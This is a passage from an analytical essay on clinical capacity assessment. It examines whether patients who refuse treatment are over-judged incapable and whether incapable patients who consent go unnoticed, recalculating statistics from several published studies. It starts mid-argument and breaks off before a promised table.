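Patients who disagreed were about four times as likely to lack capacity (75% compared with 19%), not 13 times as likely.

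Spencer and colleagues then used a regression model to adjust for how serious the decision's consequences were and whether the assessor was a doctor or a nurse. The odds ratio for not agreeing rose to 21.8 (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 118.8). The interval is wide because there were only 72 assessments, but even its lower end is a substantial association. Odds ratios tend to grow when a model includes other strong predictors, even ones unrelated to agreement, so the rise from 13 to 21.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the other two factors had been hiding part of the effect.

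Both of the other factors were strong predictors. The odds ratio was 24.4 for more severe consequences and 14.9 for assessment by a doctor. How far risk should affect a finding of capacity is a separate question. Nurses found 18 of their 21 patients capable, while doctors found 18 of their 51 capable. This difference may reflect which patients they saw rather than leniency by the nurses, because most of the nurses' patients had agreed to the intervention, while doctors carried out all the second opinions, which usually followed a refusal. A model based on 72 assessments can't separate these influences very precisely.

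The patients' answers alone predicted most of the King's verdicts. Judging patients capable if they agreed and incapable otherwise would have matched the recorded verdict in 56 of the 72 assessments (78%), with a kappa of 0.56. Marson's doctors agreed with one another slightly less when judging patients with Alzheimer's disease, with a kappa of no more than 0.48, though the comparison is rough because the patients were so different.

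The 40 patients who "did not agree" included some who could not express a choice and some whose choice nobody had documented, as well as those who refused. Under the Mental Capacity Act, patients who cannot communicate a choice lack capacity, so including them would strengthen the association between not agreeing and lacking capacity even if refusal made no difference. Spencer and colleagues do not report how many of these patients there were. To explain the whole association, they would have to make up about 28 of the 30 patients in the group who lacked capacity. That is very unlikely, because assessors recorded an inability to communicate in only four patients, although they often did not record whether a patient could communicate.

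Assessors recorded little about why they reached their verdicts. In 38 of the 72 assessments, they recorded nothing about any of the four abilities in the Act. Spencer and colleagues' standard required assessors to document all the statutory criteria and either justify the timing of the assessment or describe attempts to help the patient decide. None of the 21 assessments in the first month met it.

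Spencer and colleagues tried to improve capacity assessments with training. In February 2013 the lead auditor explained the standard to the team's trainee doctors and nurses and presented it to the doctors who covered the service out of hours. Posters went up in the offices, and doctors received weekly emails. Two of that month's 27 assessments met the standard, but by July the number was back to zero out of 24. Under a more lenient standard, which required only the statutory criteria, 2, 6 and 2 assessments passed in the three months audited. Spencer and colleagues concluded that they could not show that the training had any effect.

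Poor notes do not prove that the assessments were poor. A doctor who wrote only "lacks capacity" may have examined the patient's understanding carefully, or may have relied on the refusal alone.

### Two explanations for the same figures

Spencer and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been applying an outcome test, judging capacity by what the patient decided, when the law requires them to judge her ability to decide. Alternatively, the results may reflect which patients were assessed. Second opinions at King's usually followed a refusal by a patient who might have a mental disorder and who risked serious harm, so a high rate of incapacity among these patients was "largely expected". Spencer and colleagues are also somewhat reassured that assessors found some patients capable despite a refusal with serious consequences.

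Selection could in principle account for the whole table. Suppose that 160 patients in the hospital had refused treatment and that 30 of them (19%) lacked capacity, the same proportion as among the patients in the audit who agreed. Suppose also that ward doctors noticed confusion in all 30, referred them along with 10 others who had capacity, and let the remaining 120 refuse without an assessment. Accurate assessors would then have found that 30 of the 40 patients referred lacked capacity. This would match the King's figures exactly, even though refusal had no connection with incapacity and did not influence any assessor. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when people check only some cases and choose them by a feature related to the outcome.

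An outcome test, in which assessors treat disagreement as a sign of incapacity, could produce the same table even if the 40 patients who did not agree were just as able as the 32 who did.

The month-by-month figures show how much the rate of incapacity can depend on who is assessed. In November 2011, when few of the assessed patients had agreed to the intervention, assessors found 29% of them capable. In the later months about half had agreed, and assessors found nearly 60% capable. The last row of the table below applies the overall rates, 81% for patients who agreed and 25% for the rest, to each month's mix of patients:

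| | November 2011 | February 2013 | July 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 21 | 27 | 24 |
| Patients who agreed | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Patients found capable | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Number expected from the mix | 8 | 15 | 13 |

The rise in findings of capacity was not statistically significant, and the change in mix accounts for most of it. The mix may have changed because assessments for psychiatric admission became more common. At the time, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, recommended assessing every patient's capacity on admission to a psychiatric hospital, which would include patients who agree to be admitted.

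The larger South London study points to selection more directly. Over its 45 months, the proportion of admissions with a documented assessment rose from 5% to more than 17%, while the proportion of assessed patients who lacked capacity fell by about 0.4 percentage points a month. Brown and colleagues suggest that staff at first assessed mainly patients whose incapacity was obvious and later began to assess others more routinely. Other explanations are possible, but this one fits a selection effect well. A selection effect does not rule out an outcome test, because assessors could also be swayed by what the selected patients decide.

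Researchers could test whether selective assessment explains the link between refusal and findings of incapacity by assessing everyone offered a particular treatment, whether they accept or refuse it. They would score each patient's abilities with a structured interview, then compare clinicians' verdicts on accepting and refusing patients with similar scores. If clinicians still found incapacity more often among those who refused, selection could not be the reason. However, the researchers would usually know the patient's choice too, and it might influence their scores.

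Researchers could avoid that problem with an experiment. They could film one interview with two endings, one in which the patient accepts treatment and one in which she refuses it, and randomly assign clinicians to watch one version. Any consistent difference in the verdicts would have to come from the ending. The patient would need to see merit on both sides, so that neither choice seemed inconsistent with what she had just said. The experiment would show only whether refusal affects clinicians' verdicts, not whether it should.

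### Discussions about compulsory admission

Spencer and colleagues had only the written notes, but Fistein, Clare and colleagues (2016), in *Tensions between policy and practice*, recorded seven discussions in the east of England as professionals decided whether to detain someone in a psychiatric hospital. Each discussion involved doctors and an approved mental health professional, a specially trained practitioner (often a social worker) who also has to agree to the detention.

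The professionals discussed capacity in every case that ended with the patient in hospital, although the Mental Health Act does not make incapacity a condition of detention. Whenever they recommended detention, they described the patient as unable to understand her illness or need for treatment. In the one case where everyone agreed on a voluntary admission, a psychiatrist said the patient seemed willing to come in, to understand why, and to have capacity.

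Fistein and colleagues saw no evidence of a formal capacity assessment in these discussions. The professionals appeared to infer incapacity from a patient's failure to agree wholeheartedly. One psychiatrist argued that there was "something almost cognitively lacking" in a patient because, after a long discussion, she would ask, "Can I go home then?" Her question might have shown that she had not taken in what the doctors had told her, or equally that she had taken it in and still wanted to go home. The obvious way to find out would be to ask her what the doctors had said and why they wanted her to stay.

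Fistein and colleagues also interviewed 16 practitioners, nearly all of them psychiatrists, about 112 past cases. Most of the practitioners attributed treatment refusal to a "lack of insight", and they saw this, more than incapacity as the Mental Capacity Act defines it, as the justification for detention. The term makes it easy to reason in a circle. If a patient is judged to lack insight mainly because she disagrees with her diagnosis, that judgement isn't an independent reason to discount her disagreement.

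Seven discussions is a small sample. Because the law did not require a finding of incapacity, the professionals did not have to test for it properly, and they might be more careful when a decision depends on capacity. A patient's agreement also did not always remove their doubts. In one discussion, they considered whether a patient was consenting to a voluntary admission, and questioned her understanding because her answer to that question had been almost unintelligible. Still, the recordings are evidence that some professionals do use an outcome test, which the figures from King's could not establish.

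### Why refusals get closer scrutiny

When a patient agrees to treatment, nobody has a practical need to decide whether she has capacity, because even if she lacked it, the doctors would probably consider the same treatment to be in her best interests. Spencer and colleagues point out that capacity is easier to presume when there is no dispute. One of the psychiatrists whom Kane and colleagues interviewed compared capacity assessments to other medical tests, which aren't worth doing if either result would lead to the same action. The psychiatrist was talking about refusals that could not safely be overridden, but a doctor with a willing patient could easily think the same way. Doctors in a busy hospital also have little time for an assessment that seems unlikely to change the treatment.

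The presumption of capacity can seem to justify leaving consenting patients unassessed, but it applies equally to patients who refuse. In 2014 a House of Lords committee reviewing the Mental Capacity Act criticised professionals for not always presuming capacity when they should, for seldom carrying out assessments, and for often doing them badly. It described the presumption as "widely misunderstood by those involved in care". Staff who rely on the presumption when a patient agrees and forget it when she refuses are using it to avoid assessments that nobody wants, when its purpose is to protect her right to decide.

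Specialists report similar misunderstandings among the colleagues who refer patients to them. Ganzini and colleagues surveyed 395 psychiatrists, geriatricians and psychologists about the mistakes that referring clinicians make, such as treating capacity as all or nothing when it is specific to a decision. In a later article they listed ten myths about capacity. Two of these are that clinicians can presume that patients who go against medical advice lack capacity, and that patients who follow it don't need to be assessed. A clinician who believed both would refer only patients who refuse and expect to hear that they lack capacity. The survey can't show how many clinicians think like this, because it collected the impressions of specialists, who see only referred patients.

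Research in general psychology suggests a further cause. In 1992 Ditto and Lopez had students test themselves for a made-up enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper. Students for whom the result was bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. Ditto and Lopez used the term motivated scepticism for this tendency to demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions. In 2008 Kennedy and Pronin reported that people tend to see bias in those who disagree with them, and see more of it when the disagreement is greater. Neither study concerned capacity. If the findings carry over to hospitals, a doctor would examine a patient's thin reasons for refusing more closely than equally thin reasons for agreeing, and would more readily suspect a problem with the thinking of a patient who refused.

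Some liaison psychiatrists recognise this danger in themselves. One told Kane and colleagues how easy it is to "set the anchor pretty close to your own perspective" when judging someone else's decision. Others said referring teams sometimes wanted a particular verdict because of the outcome it would allow. One team had cared for a young patient with a chronic illness for many years and had come to treat him almost as parents would. The psychiatrist suspected the team would have preferred a finding of incapacity, which would have let it make his end-of-life decisions.

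Refusal can also make the interview harder. A patient who knows that the doctors disagree with her may become defensive or see the assessor as someone sent to overrule her, while a patient who agrees has less reason to hold back. One man refusing treatment understood the purpose of every question and answered little more than yes or no. His psychiatrist found him capable but remained uneasy, and a different assessor could have taken his short answers as a sign that he was unable to weigh the decision.

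However, clinicians do not always want to keep a refusing patient. In 75 of the New York cases, the records gave both the referring doctor's and the psychiatrist's opinion of the patient's capacity. When the referring doctor judged a patient incapable, the psychiatrist agreed 80% of the time. The referring doctors judged 24 patients capable, but the psychiatrists agreed about only nine of them (37.5%). About half of the other 15 were threatening to leave the hospital, compared with one of the 10 patients whom only the referring doctor considered incapable.

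*Psychiatric Evaluation of Mental Capacity in the General Hospital* acknowledges that these numbers are too small to prove anything. It suggests that doctors may wish, consciously or not, that a troublesome patient had capacity so that they could let the patient go, or that they may be reluctant to hold anyone by force. Similarly, a psychiatrist in Kane's study noticed that ward staff sometimes didn't ask for an assessment before letting angry patients discharge themselves, although drugs or withdrawal had probably impaired the patients' judgment.

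## Unnoticed incapacity in patients who accept treatment

Doctors seldom ask for an assessment when a patient agrees with them, so referral records can't show how many agreeing patients lack capacity. The only way to find out is to assess patients whether or not anyone has doubted their capacity. Most researchers who did this on medical wards judged between a quarter and 40% of patients incapable, and the patients' own clinicians often missed more than half of those whose incapacity was not obvious. Most of the missed patients had probably accepted their treatment, but this is partly an inference because few researchers recorded who accepted and who refused.

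### Medical wards in London and Lausanne

The best-known figures come from Raymont, Bingley and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*. Over 18 months they recruited 302 consecutive patients with acute medical illnesses. They counted 72 as incapable without an interview because these patients were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. The researchers assessed the remaining 159 with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and judged that 50 (31%) lacked capacity. The clinical teams had recognised incapacity in only 12 of the 50. According to Science News' *Medical Decisions in Question*, the teams had not wrongly doubted the capacity of any of the other 109.

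| | Researchers: incapable | Researchers: capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: incapable | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Clinicians: capable | 38 | 109 | 147 |
| Total | 50 | 109 | 159 |

With the researchers' verdict as the reference assessment, the clinicians' sensitivity was 12 out of 50 (24%) and their specificity was 109 out of 109 (100%). They agreed with the researchers about 121 of the 159 patients, or 76%. That is not much of an achievement, since a clinician who called everybody capable would have agreed about 109 (69%). Chance agreement works out at 0.658, so

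$$\kappa = \frac{0.761 - 0.658}{1 - 0.658} \approx 0.30$$

The 24% applies only to patients whom the researchers could interview. Clinicians could hardly have overlooked incapacity in an unconscious patient. If they recognised it in all 72 patients who were not interviewed, they recognised it in 84 of the 122 incapable patients in the whole sample, or 69%, and missed it only in patients who could hold a conversation.

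The researchers' wider estimate that at least 40% of the 302 patients lacked capacity also comes from those 122 patients. This estimate is a minimum because it counts none of the 71 unassessed patients as lacking capacity. If 31% of them had also lacked it, the figure would be 48%.

Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, reported a similar overall rate at the university hospital in Lausanne but a rather different pattern of mistakes. Of 195 medical inpatients, 52 (27%) lacked capacity. In 38 of these it was obvious, and a senior psychiatrist identified the other 14 by examining the remaining 157 patients. Members of the medical team separately said whether they thought each patient had capacity. The percentages Fassassi and colleagues give correspond to these counts:

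| | Recognised, of the 14 incapable patients | Wrongly doubted, of the 143 capable patients |
|---|---|---|
| Resident (junior doctor) | 5 (36%) | 5 |
| Nurse | 7 (50%) | 8 |
| Chief resident | 8 (57%) | 5 |

In Lausanne, the residents doubted the capacity of 10 patients in all, the nurses of 15 and the chief residents of 13, while the psychiatrist found 14 incapable. The staff therefore doubted about as many patients as the psychiatrist did, but often different ones. In London, the clinicians doubted the capacity of far fewer patients than the researchers did.

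Fassassi and colleagues also report that the majority decision of the resident, nurse and chief resident identified 79% of the incapable patients, or 11 of the 14. This can't be right, because a majority needs two of the three votes for each patient, or at least 22 votes for 11 patients, and the table shows only 20. A majority could have identified at most 10 of the 14 (71%). Teams may well do better than individuals, but the advantage is smaller than the article suggests.

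Some of the apparent mistakes in Lausanne may reflect changes in the patients' capacity between assessments. Two of the patients whom supervising doctors judged capable but the psychiatrist judged incapable had delirium or another acute confusional state that fluctuated, so both judgments could have been right when they were made.

### Cancer patients who had agreed to treatment

The clearest evidence about patients who accept treatment comes from Japan. In *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues (2015) studied 114 people aged 65 or over who were newly diagnosed with lymphoma or multiple myeloma and were about to start chemotherapy or had started it within the past week. They made sure everyone had received the same explanation of the treatment. A psychiatrist then held a structured interview with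 each patient and rated their competence from 0 (entirely incompetent) to 4 (fully competent).

The psychiatrist placed 28 patients (25%) below level 4. On the day of each interview, the researchers asked the patient's doctor about the patient's capacity, without revealing the result. The doctors thought that three patients lacked capacity, all of them among the 28, which gives a sensitivity of 11% and a specificity of 100%.

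The article gives a kappa of −0.54 for these results, which would mean that the doctors and the psychiatrist agreed much less often than chance would predict. The article's own counts rule that out. Doctor and psychiatrist agreed about 3 incapable and 86 capable patients, so observed agreement was 89 out of 114, or 0.781. Chance agreement follows from how often each found incapacity:

$$\frac{3}{114}\times\frac{28}{114} + \frac{111}{114}\times\frac{86}{114} \approx 0.741$$

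$$\kappa = \frac{0.781 - 0.741}{1 - 0.741} \approx 0.15$$

Agreement was still poor, and the correction doesn't affect the finding that doctors missed 25 of the 28 patients.

A more serious worry is that the researchers may have set the threshold for competence too high. Half of the 28 patients they counted as incapable were at level 3, one step short of full competence. Some of the 12 items in the interview also go beyond the four abilities, such as whether the patient "wants to get better" and whether she avoids waiving responsibility for the decision. A patient who would rather leave the choice to her doctor could lose marks without lacking any of the four. If only levels 0 to 2 had counted as incapacity, there would have been 14 incapable patients, and the doctors would have recognised at most three of them (21%). Even if only the seven patients at level 0, whom the psychiatrist had rated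 entirely incompetent, had counted, the doctors would have recognised at most three (43%).

Sugano and colleagues suggest that doctors overestimated these patients' capacity partly because none of the incapable patients had refused the chemotherapy. A refusal might have led the doctors to reconsider. This is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no incapable patients who refused. They also suggest that relatives, who often play a large part in medical decisions in Japan, may have covered for patients during the consent discussion.

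The 56 German patients in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* had also agreed to treatment. Their mean MacCAT-T score for understanding was 3.33 out of 6, and at least one patient scored zero. Many were unsure whether their disease was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms.

These scores alone don't show that any of the patients lacked capacity. A low score might also reflect a poor explanation or a patient too anxious to take it in, although the researchers found no significant association between the scores and anxiety or depression. The interviews do show that a signed consent form is weak evidence of understanding, even for a decision this serious.

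Poor understanding may also be easy to overlook. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026), patients with early Alzheimer's disease scored significantly lower than healthy people on the understanding part of the MacCAT-T, but not on appreciation, reasoning or expressing a choice. Such a patient can state a preference and give sensible reasons for it. Her doctor might notice the problem only by asking her to explain the treatment back, and has little reason to ask if she has just agreed to it.

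### How common it is across studies

Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?*, reviewed 43 high-quality studies of capacity to make treatment decisions, leaving out people with severe mental illness. They estimated that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity (95% confidence interval 18% to 35%), compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised 42% of the incapable patients (30% to 53%).

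They also report that clinicians who did find incapacity were usually right. The positive likelihood ratio was 7.9, which means that clinicians were 7.9 times as likely to judge an incapable patient incapable as they were to judge a capable one incapable. If they did so for 42% of incapable patients, they did so for about 5% of capable ones (0.42 ÷ 7.9). For 1,000 medical inpatients, the figures would look roughly like this:

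| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians judge incapable | 109 | 39 | 148 |
| Clinicians judge or assume capable | 151 | 701 | 852 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

On these numbers, clinicians miss almost four incapable patients for every capable patient they wrongly judge incapable. The likelihood ratio is imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 13), but even at 2.7, clinicians would wrongly judge about 115 capable patients incapable, fewer than the 151 incapable patients they miss.

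These errors probably aren't split evenly between patients who accept treatment and patients who refuse it. If doctors mostly question capacity when a patient refuses, many of the 39 would have refused and most of the 151 would have agreed. The pooled figures can't confirm this because they don't separate patients who agreed from those who refused.

Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies and found somewhat higher rates of incapacity, 34% in medical settings (25% to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric ones (39% to 51%). They report that the difference between the settings was not significant (p = 0.92), but that p-value seems far too high for two intervals that overlap so little. A simple comparison would give about 0.05, so incapacity may well be more common in psychiatry.

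An average like this doesn't apply to every ward. Science News describes an earlier American study, directed by Appelbaum and Grisso, in which nearly all of 82 patients with chronic heart disease had capacity. Those patients were mostly middle-aged, while the London patients were mostly elderly.

Newer estimates are scarce. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2026) still relies on the 26% and 42% figures from 2011. The review *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) reports that formal assessment in intensive care finds far fewer patients capable than doctors' judgment alone does, which is the same pattern in a much sicker group.

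### Voluntary psychiatric patients

Psychiatric inpatients who are not detained have usually agreed to come in, or at least have not resisted. In a study of 112 patients, including the 55 Maudsley patients whom two researchers interviewed separately, 49 (44%) lacked capacity to decide about their main medication. Thirty of the 49 were detained under the Mental Health Act. The other 19, a quarter of the study's 76 voluntary patients, had not objected to treatment.

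A larger study on three London wards followed. NEJM Clinician reports that the researchers assessed 338 consecutive patients, typically two days after admission, and found that 60% lacked capacity to make treatment decisions. King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008) reports that more than a third of those without capacity were being treated outside the Mental Health Act. Lepping (2011), in *Overestimating patients' capacity*, instead gives the share of voluntary patients who lacked capacity, which was 39%.

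The researchers also rated how willingly 200 of these patients accepted treatment, on a seven-point scale from complete rejection to active participation. Of the 120 voluntary patients, 47 lacked capacity. Only 3 of these 47 rejected treatment even partly, while 15 were reluctant and 29 accepted it at least passively. Excluding the 18 who rejected treatment or were reluctant leaves at most 102 voluntary patients who accepted it, so at least 28% of those who accepted (29 of 102) lacked capacity. Published figures rarely allow a rate to be calculated for accepting patients alone.

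The researchers required more ability for riskier decisions. If they considered acceptance safer, they may have required less ability of patients who accepted treatment than of those who refused, which would make 28% a conservative estimate.

It is less certain whether ward staff had noticed, because neither study compared the researchers' verdicts with what staff believed about these patients. At the time of the interviews, English law still allowed hospitals to admit people without detaining them if they lacked capacity but did not object, so staff may have known that some of these patients could not decide.

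Written records suggest that staff seldom checked, though. Brown and colleagues searched South London records and found a documented capacity assessment for 4% of voluntary patients. If a quarter of these patients lacked capacity, as in the smaller Maudsley study, at most one in six of those lacking capacity had a documented assessment. The share would be lower if any of the assessed patients had capacity.

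### Were the missed patients really incapable, and had they consented?

The argument that unnoticed incapacity is widespread depends on the reference assessments, which may be too strict. Researchers in London and Lausanne assessed acute medical patients after setting aside those who were obviously incapable. They judged 50 of 159 patients incapable in London (31%) and 14 of 157 in Lausanne (9%). Age doesn't explain the gap, because the Lausanne patients were slightly older on average.

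Differences in illness, or in how each team decided who was obviously incapable, might explain some of the gap. But a stricter threshold in London could also produce it, and the clinicians' performance would then look much better. If only 14 of the London patients really lacked capacity, including the 12 whom clinicians identified, sensitivity would be 86% instead of 24%.

Strict assessors can't fully explain the missed cases, however. The Lausanne psychiatrist found few patients incapable, and the residents still missed 9 of those 14. Her judgment doesn't prove that the patients lacked capacity, since Fassassi and colleagues had no second psychiatrist to check it against. Expert raters have agreed fairly well about medical inpatients when judging the same interviews, but they could have shared a threshold for capacity that was too high.

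The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, because they had not necessarily assessed the patients they were asked about, while the researchers had just finished a structured interview. The geriatrician Jason Karlawish made a related point to Science News when he called for research into whether researchers, clinicians and families would agree if they all had the same interview information. If the London clinicians had done that interview, they might have found many of the 38 patients incapable themselves. The problem would then be that they hadn't checked, and better judgment would do little to correct it.

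Lepping reports a survey in which senior nurses in North Wales judged the capacity of 688 inpatients. They thought that 21% of those on medical wards lacked capacity for at least complex decisions. Interview studies have found higher rates, which Lepping takes as evidence that staff still underestimate incapacity. But nobody interviewed the Welsh patients with a structured instrument, so they may have been more able than the patients in those studies.

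Sugano and colleagues excluded 14 people with severe cognitive impairment and 16 who were too physically ill. Leaving these patients out makes incapacity look rarer than it is, but it also makes doctors look worse at recognising it, because it removes the easiest cases. Samples also leave out people who decline to take part in research. In the larger psychiatric study, patients whom the researchers did not interview were refusing treatment more often than those they did. If that is also true on medical wards, the people in these samples are more inclined to agree to treatment than patients in general.

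That makes it more likely that most of the 38 missed patients in London had accepted treatment, although the published figures don't show this. Lepping notes that Raymont and colleagues saw little conflict between patients and doctors over treatment. Matthew Hotopf, the psychiatrist who led the London research, told Science News that the most troubling result was how much the incapable patients tended to trust doctors who had not recognised their difficulties. If none of the 38 had accepted, nearly a quarter of all the interviewed patients would have been refusing treatment without anyone thinking they lacked capacity. If a more believable 16 (one in ten of those interviewed) had been refusing, and all of them were among the 38, the other 22 would still have been accepting.

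A few incapable patients in these samples did refuse. One of the 14 in Lausanne refused tests on a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs, despite scoring 29 out of 30 on a standard test of cognition. Okai and colleagues found that refusal was among the strongest risk factors for incapacity in psychiatric patients, so incapacity is probably less common among patients who accept treatment than among patients overall.

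The rate of incapacity among patients who accept treatment need not be much lower than the rate among all patients, because most patients accept. Suppose that 26 of 100 inpatients lack capacity, and that 10 refuse treatment, 6 of whom lack capacity. The other 20 incapable patients are among the 90 who accept, a rate of 22%. Refusing patients would then be almost three times as likely to lack capacity as accepting patients, yet more than three-quarters of the incapable patients would have accepted treatment.

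### What an incapable patient's agreement costs

The most immediate consequence of unnoticed incapacity is that the patient's consent is invalid. In England and Wales, this can leave the doctor unprotected as well as the patient. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects doctors from liability only if they reasonably believed that the patient lacked capacity, so it does not cover a doctor who wrongly believed that the patient had capacity and relied on their signature.

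When nobody notices that a patient lacks capacity, nobody consults the people who should decide for her or looks for a treatable cause that might have let her decide for herself. An incapable woman who would once have preferred comfort to a few more months of chemotherapy may get the chemotherapy because she nodded when asked.

Patients may also agree to things other than treatment. Hotopf wanted doctors to assess and document older patients' capacity when they faced critical decisions, such as whether to accept a place in a nursing home or whether doctors should withhold treatment. A patient who agrees to move or to go without treatment, but doesn't understand the decision, could lose her home or a chance of survival.

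Legal safeguards can also fail to reach patients who accept treatment but lack the capacity to consent. Soundararajan and Hindmarsh (2025), in *Improving the Completion of Mental Capacity Act (MCA) Assessments*, audited wards for older patients with several illnesses at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. On one day in September 2022, 62 of the 65 patients aged 70 or over had a diagnosis or test score suggesting cognitive impairment or delirium. Staff had documented an assessment of capacity to consent to admission for only 17 of the 62, and only 11 had the legal authorisation that hospitals need before depriving an incapable patient of liberty. In December, after a teaching session for doctors and a week-long trial of daily discussions on one ward, the figures were 15 and 7 out of 58. The audit didn't record how many of the unassessed patients lacked capacity or how many had agreed to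 be in hospital, but it suggests that staff often don't assess capacity even when patients show plain signs of impairment.

It is unknown how often unnoticed incapacity leads to a worse result for the patient. Lepping argues that decisions made without capacity may not reflect what patients really want and may harm them, but he accepts that it is unclear whether overestimating capacity makes outcomes worse. He also cites evidence that patients who regain capacity usually approve of the treatment they received, even if it went against their wishes at the time, but this evidence covers only people who recovered enough to be asked. A patient with advancing dementia who agreed to an operation she did not understand may never be able to say whether she would have wanted it.

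## What a refusal can and cannot show about capacity

At least in psychiatry, patients who refuse treatment lack capacity more often than those who accept it, so a refusal is some evidence of incapacity. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common refusal is among patients who lack capacity than among those who have it. The difference may be small on a medical ward and large in acute psychosis. Even where it is large, a doctor who assesses only patients who refuse will miss many who accept treatment but lack capacity.

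### Refusal as a diagnostic sign

A doctor can treat a refusal like any other clinical sign, such as a fever. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{incapable}\mid\text{refuses})}{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{refuses})} = \frac{P(\text{incapable})}{P(\text{capable})}\times\frac{P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{incapable})}{P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{capable})}$$

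The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of refusal. If it equals 1, incapable and capable patients refuse equally often, and a doctor learns nothing about capacity from a refusal. The further it rises above 1, the more a refusal should make the doctor doubt the patient's capacity.

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, of whom 300 lack capacity, a share within the range that researchers have reported for medical wards. Suppose that 15% of the incapable patients refuse treatment, compared with 10% of the capable ones:

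| | Incapable | Capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Consent | 255 | 630 | 885 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If 30% of patients lack capacity, and 15% of them refuse treatment compared with 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio for a refusal is 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5. Among 1,000 patients, 45 who lack capacity and 70 who have it would refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of incapacity from 30% to 39%. Most patients who refuse would still have capacity. The likelihood ratio for consent is 85% ÷ 90%, or about 0.94, so consent lowers the probability of incapacity only from 30% to 29%.

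If the doctors assess everyone who refuses and nobody else, they find 45 of the 300 incapable patients and miss the other 255, or 85%. If they instead assessed 115 patients chosen at random, they would find about 35, only ten fewer.

The ratio also depends on what the patient is refusing. Many capable people turn down a further round of chemotherapy that offers little hope, but few turn down antibiotics for pneumonia. If only 2% of capable patients refused a treatment, and 15% of incapable patients did, the ratio would be 7.5. A refusal that hardly any capable patient would make therefore deserves more attention than a common one. These figures apply only while the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. Once the patient has explained her illness and compared her options, the doctor can learn little more about her abilities from the refusal itself.

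### How strongly refusal goes with incapacity

Published studies rarely give both rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Okai and colleagues found five studies of psychiatric patients in which those who refused treatment were more likely to be found incapable. They suspected that many researchers had reported an association only when they found one, so those five studies may make the link look more consistent than it is.

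In the larger of the two Maudsley studies, *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* (2009), Owen, David and colleagues interviewed 200 patients with the MacCAT-T and judged that 115 of them lacked capacity. Among patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders, a score for compliance with treatment separated the incapable from the capable with an area under the curve of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.94). Roughly, this means that if someone picked one incapable and one capable patient at random, the incapable patient would have the lower compliance score 86% of the time, compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to capacity.

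That is a strong association, but it covers every degree of compliance from active participation to complete rejection, so it doesn't give the likelihood ratio of a refusal. Other results for the same 200 patients allow a rough calculation. On the seven-point scale of willingness to accept treatment, where 7 is active participation, the incapable patients averaged about 3.5 and the capable ones about 5.8. Among the voluntary patients, 18 of the 47 without capacity were at least occasionally reluctant. The researchers did not report the number for the 73 voluntary patients with capacity, but their test statistic fits about four:

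$$\text{likelihood ratio} \approx \frac{18/47}{4/73} \approx 7$$

This ratio covers any reluctance, however mild. Only three voluntary patients partly or fully rejected treatment, which is far too few for a separate estimate.

Among detained patients, refusal was much less informative about capacity. Those without capacity averaged 2.6 on the scale and those with capacity 3.5, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Patients who resisted treatment were much more likely to be detained whether or not they had capacity, so most detained patients were resisting to some degree, and resistance was little help in distinguishing those who had capacity from those who didn't. However, only 12 of the detained patients had capacity.

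The ratio of seven may be too high, because the researcher who judged capacity would have known how willing each patient was, and his higher standard for riskier decisions may have counted against refusals. Some of the association between refusal and incapacity also comes from the MacCAT-T itself. To test appreciation, the interviewer asks whether the patient doubts the diagnosis and whether the treatment might help her, and a patient fails if she disagrees about her disorder without a comprehensible explanation. The researchers did not interview some of the less compliant patients, and this could have biased the ratio in either direction, because nobody knows how many of those patients had capacity.

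There is some evidence that the researcher wasn't simply marking patients down for refusing. If he had been, compliance should have predicted his verdicts best. But the patient's ability to recognise her symptoms as abnormal predicted them at least as well, with an area under the curve of 0.93 compared with 0.86 for compliance, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because a patient who accepts that her experiences are symptoms is also agreeing with her doctors.

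There seem to be no comparable figures on refusal for the medical inpatients whom Raymont's team assessed at the neighbouring hospital. But a comparison of 125 of those patients with 164 of the psychiatric patients, all able to state a clear choice, suggests that refusal would be weaker evidence of incapacity on a medical ward. Among patients who understood the information well, 39% of the psychiatric patients lacked capacity, compared with 13% of the medical patients. Of the 48 psychiatric patients who lacked capacity despite understanding well, 45 had poor appreciation. All 12 such medical patients had poor reasoning, and only two had poor appreciation.

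A patient who doesn't believe she is ill has an obvious reason to refuse treatment. A patient who can't compare her options has no particular reason to refuse, and may find it easier to go along with the doctor. So refusal is plausibly a good sign of the first problem, which is the most common kind of incapacity in psychiatry, and a poor sign of the second, which is the most common kind on medical wards. No one appears to have tested this directly.

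Incapacity is also commoner to begin with in acute psychosis. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, found that only 31% of inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses had capacity to decide about their admission and treatment. The table below repeats the invented example with a stronger link between refusal and incapacity, first with the same 300 incapable patients and then with 700:

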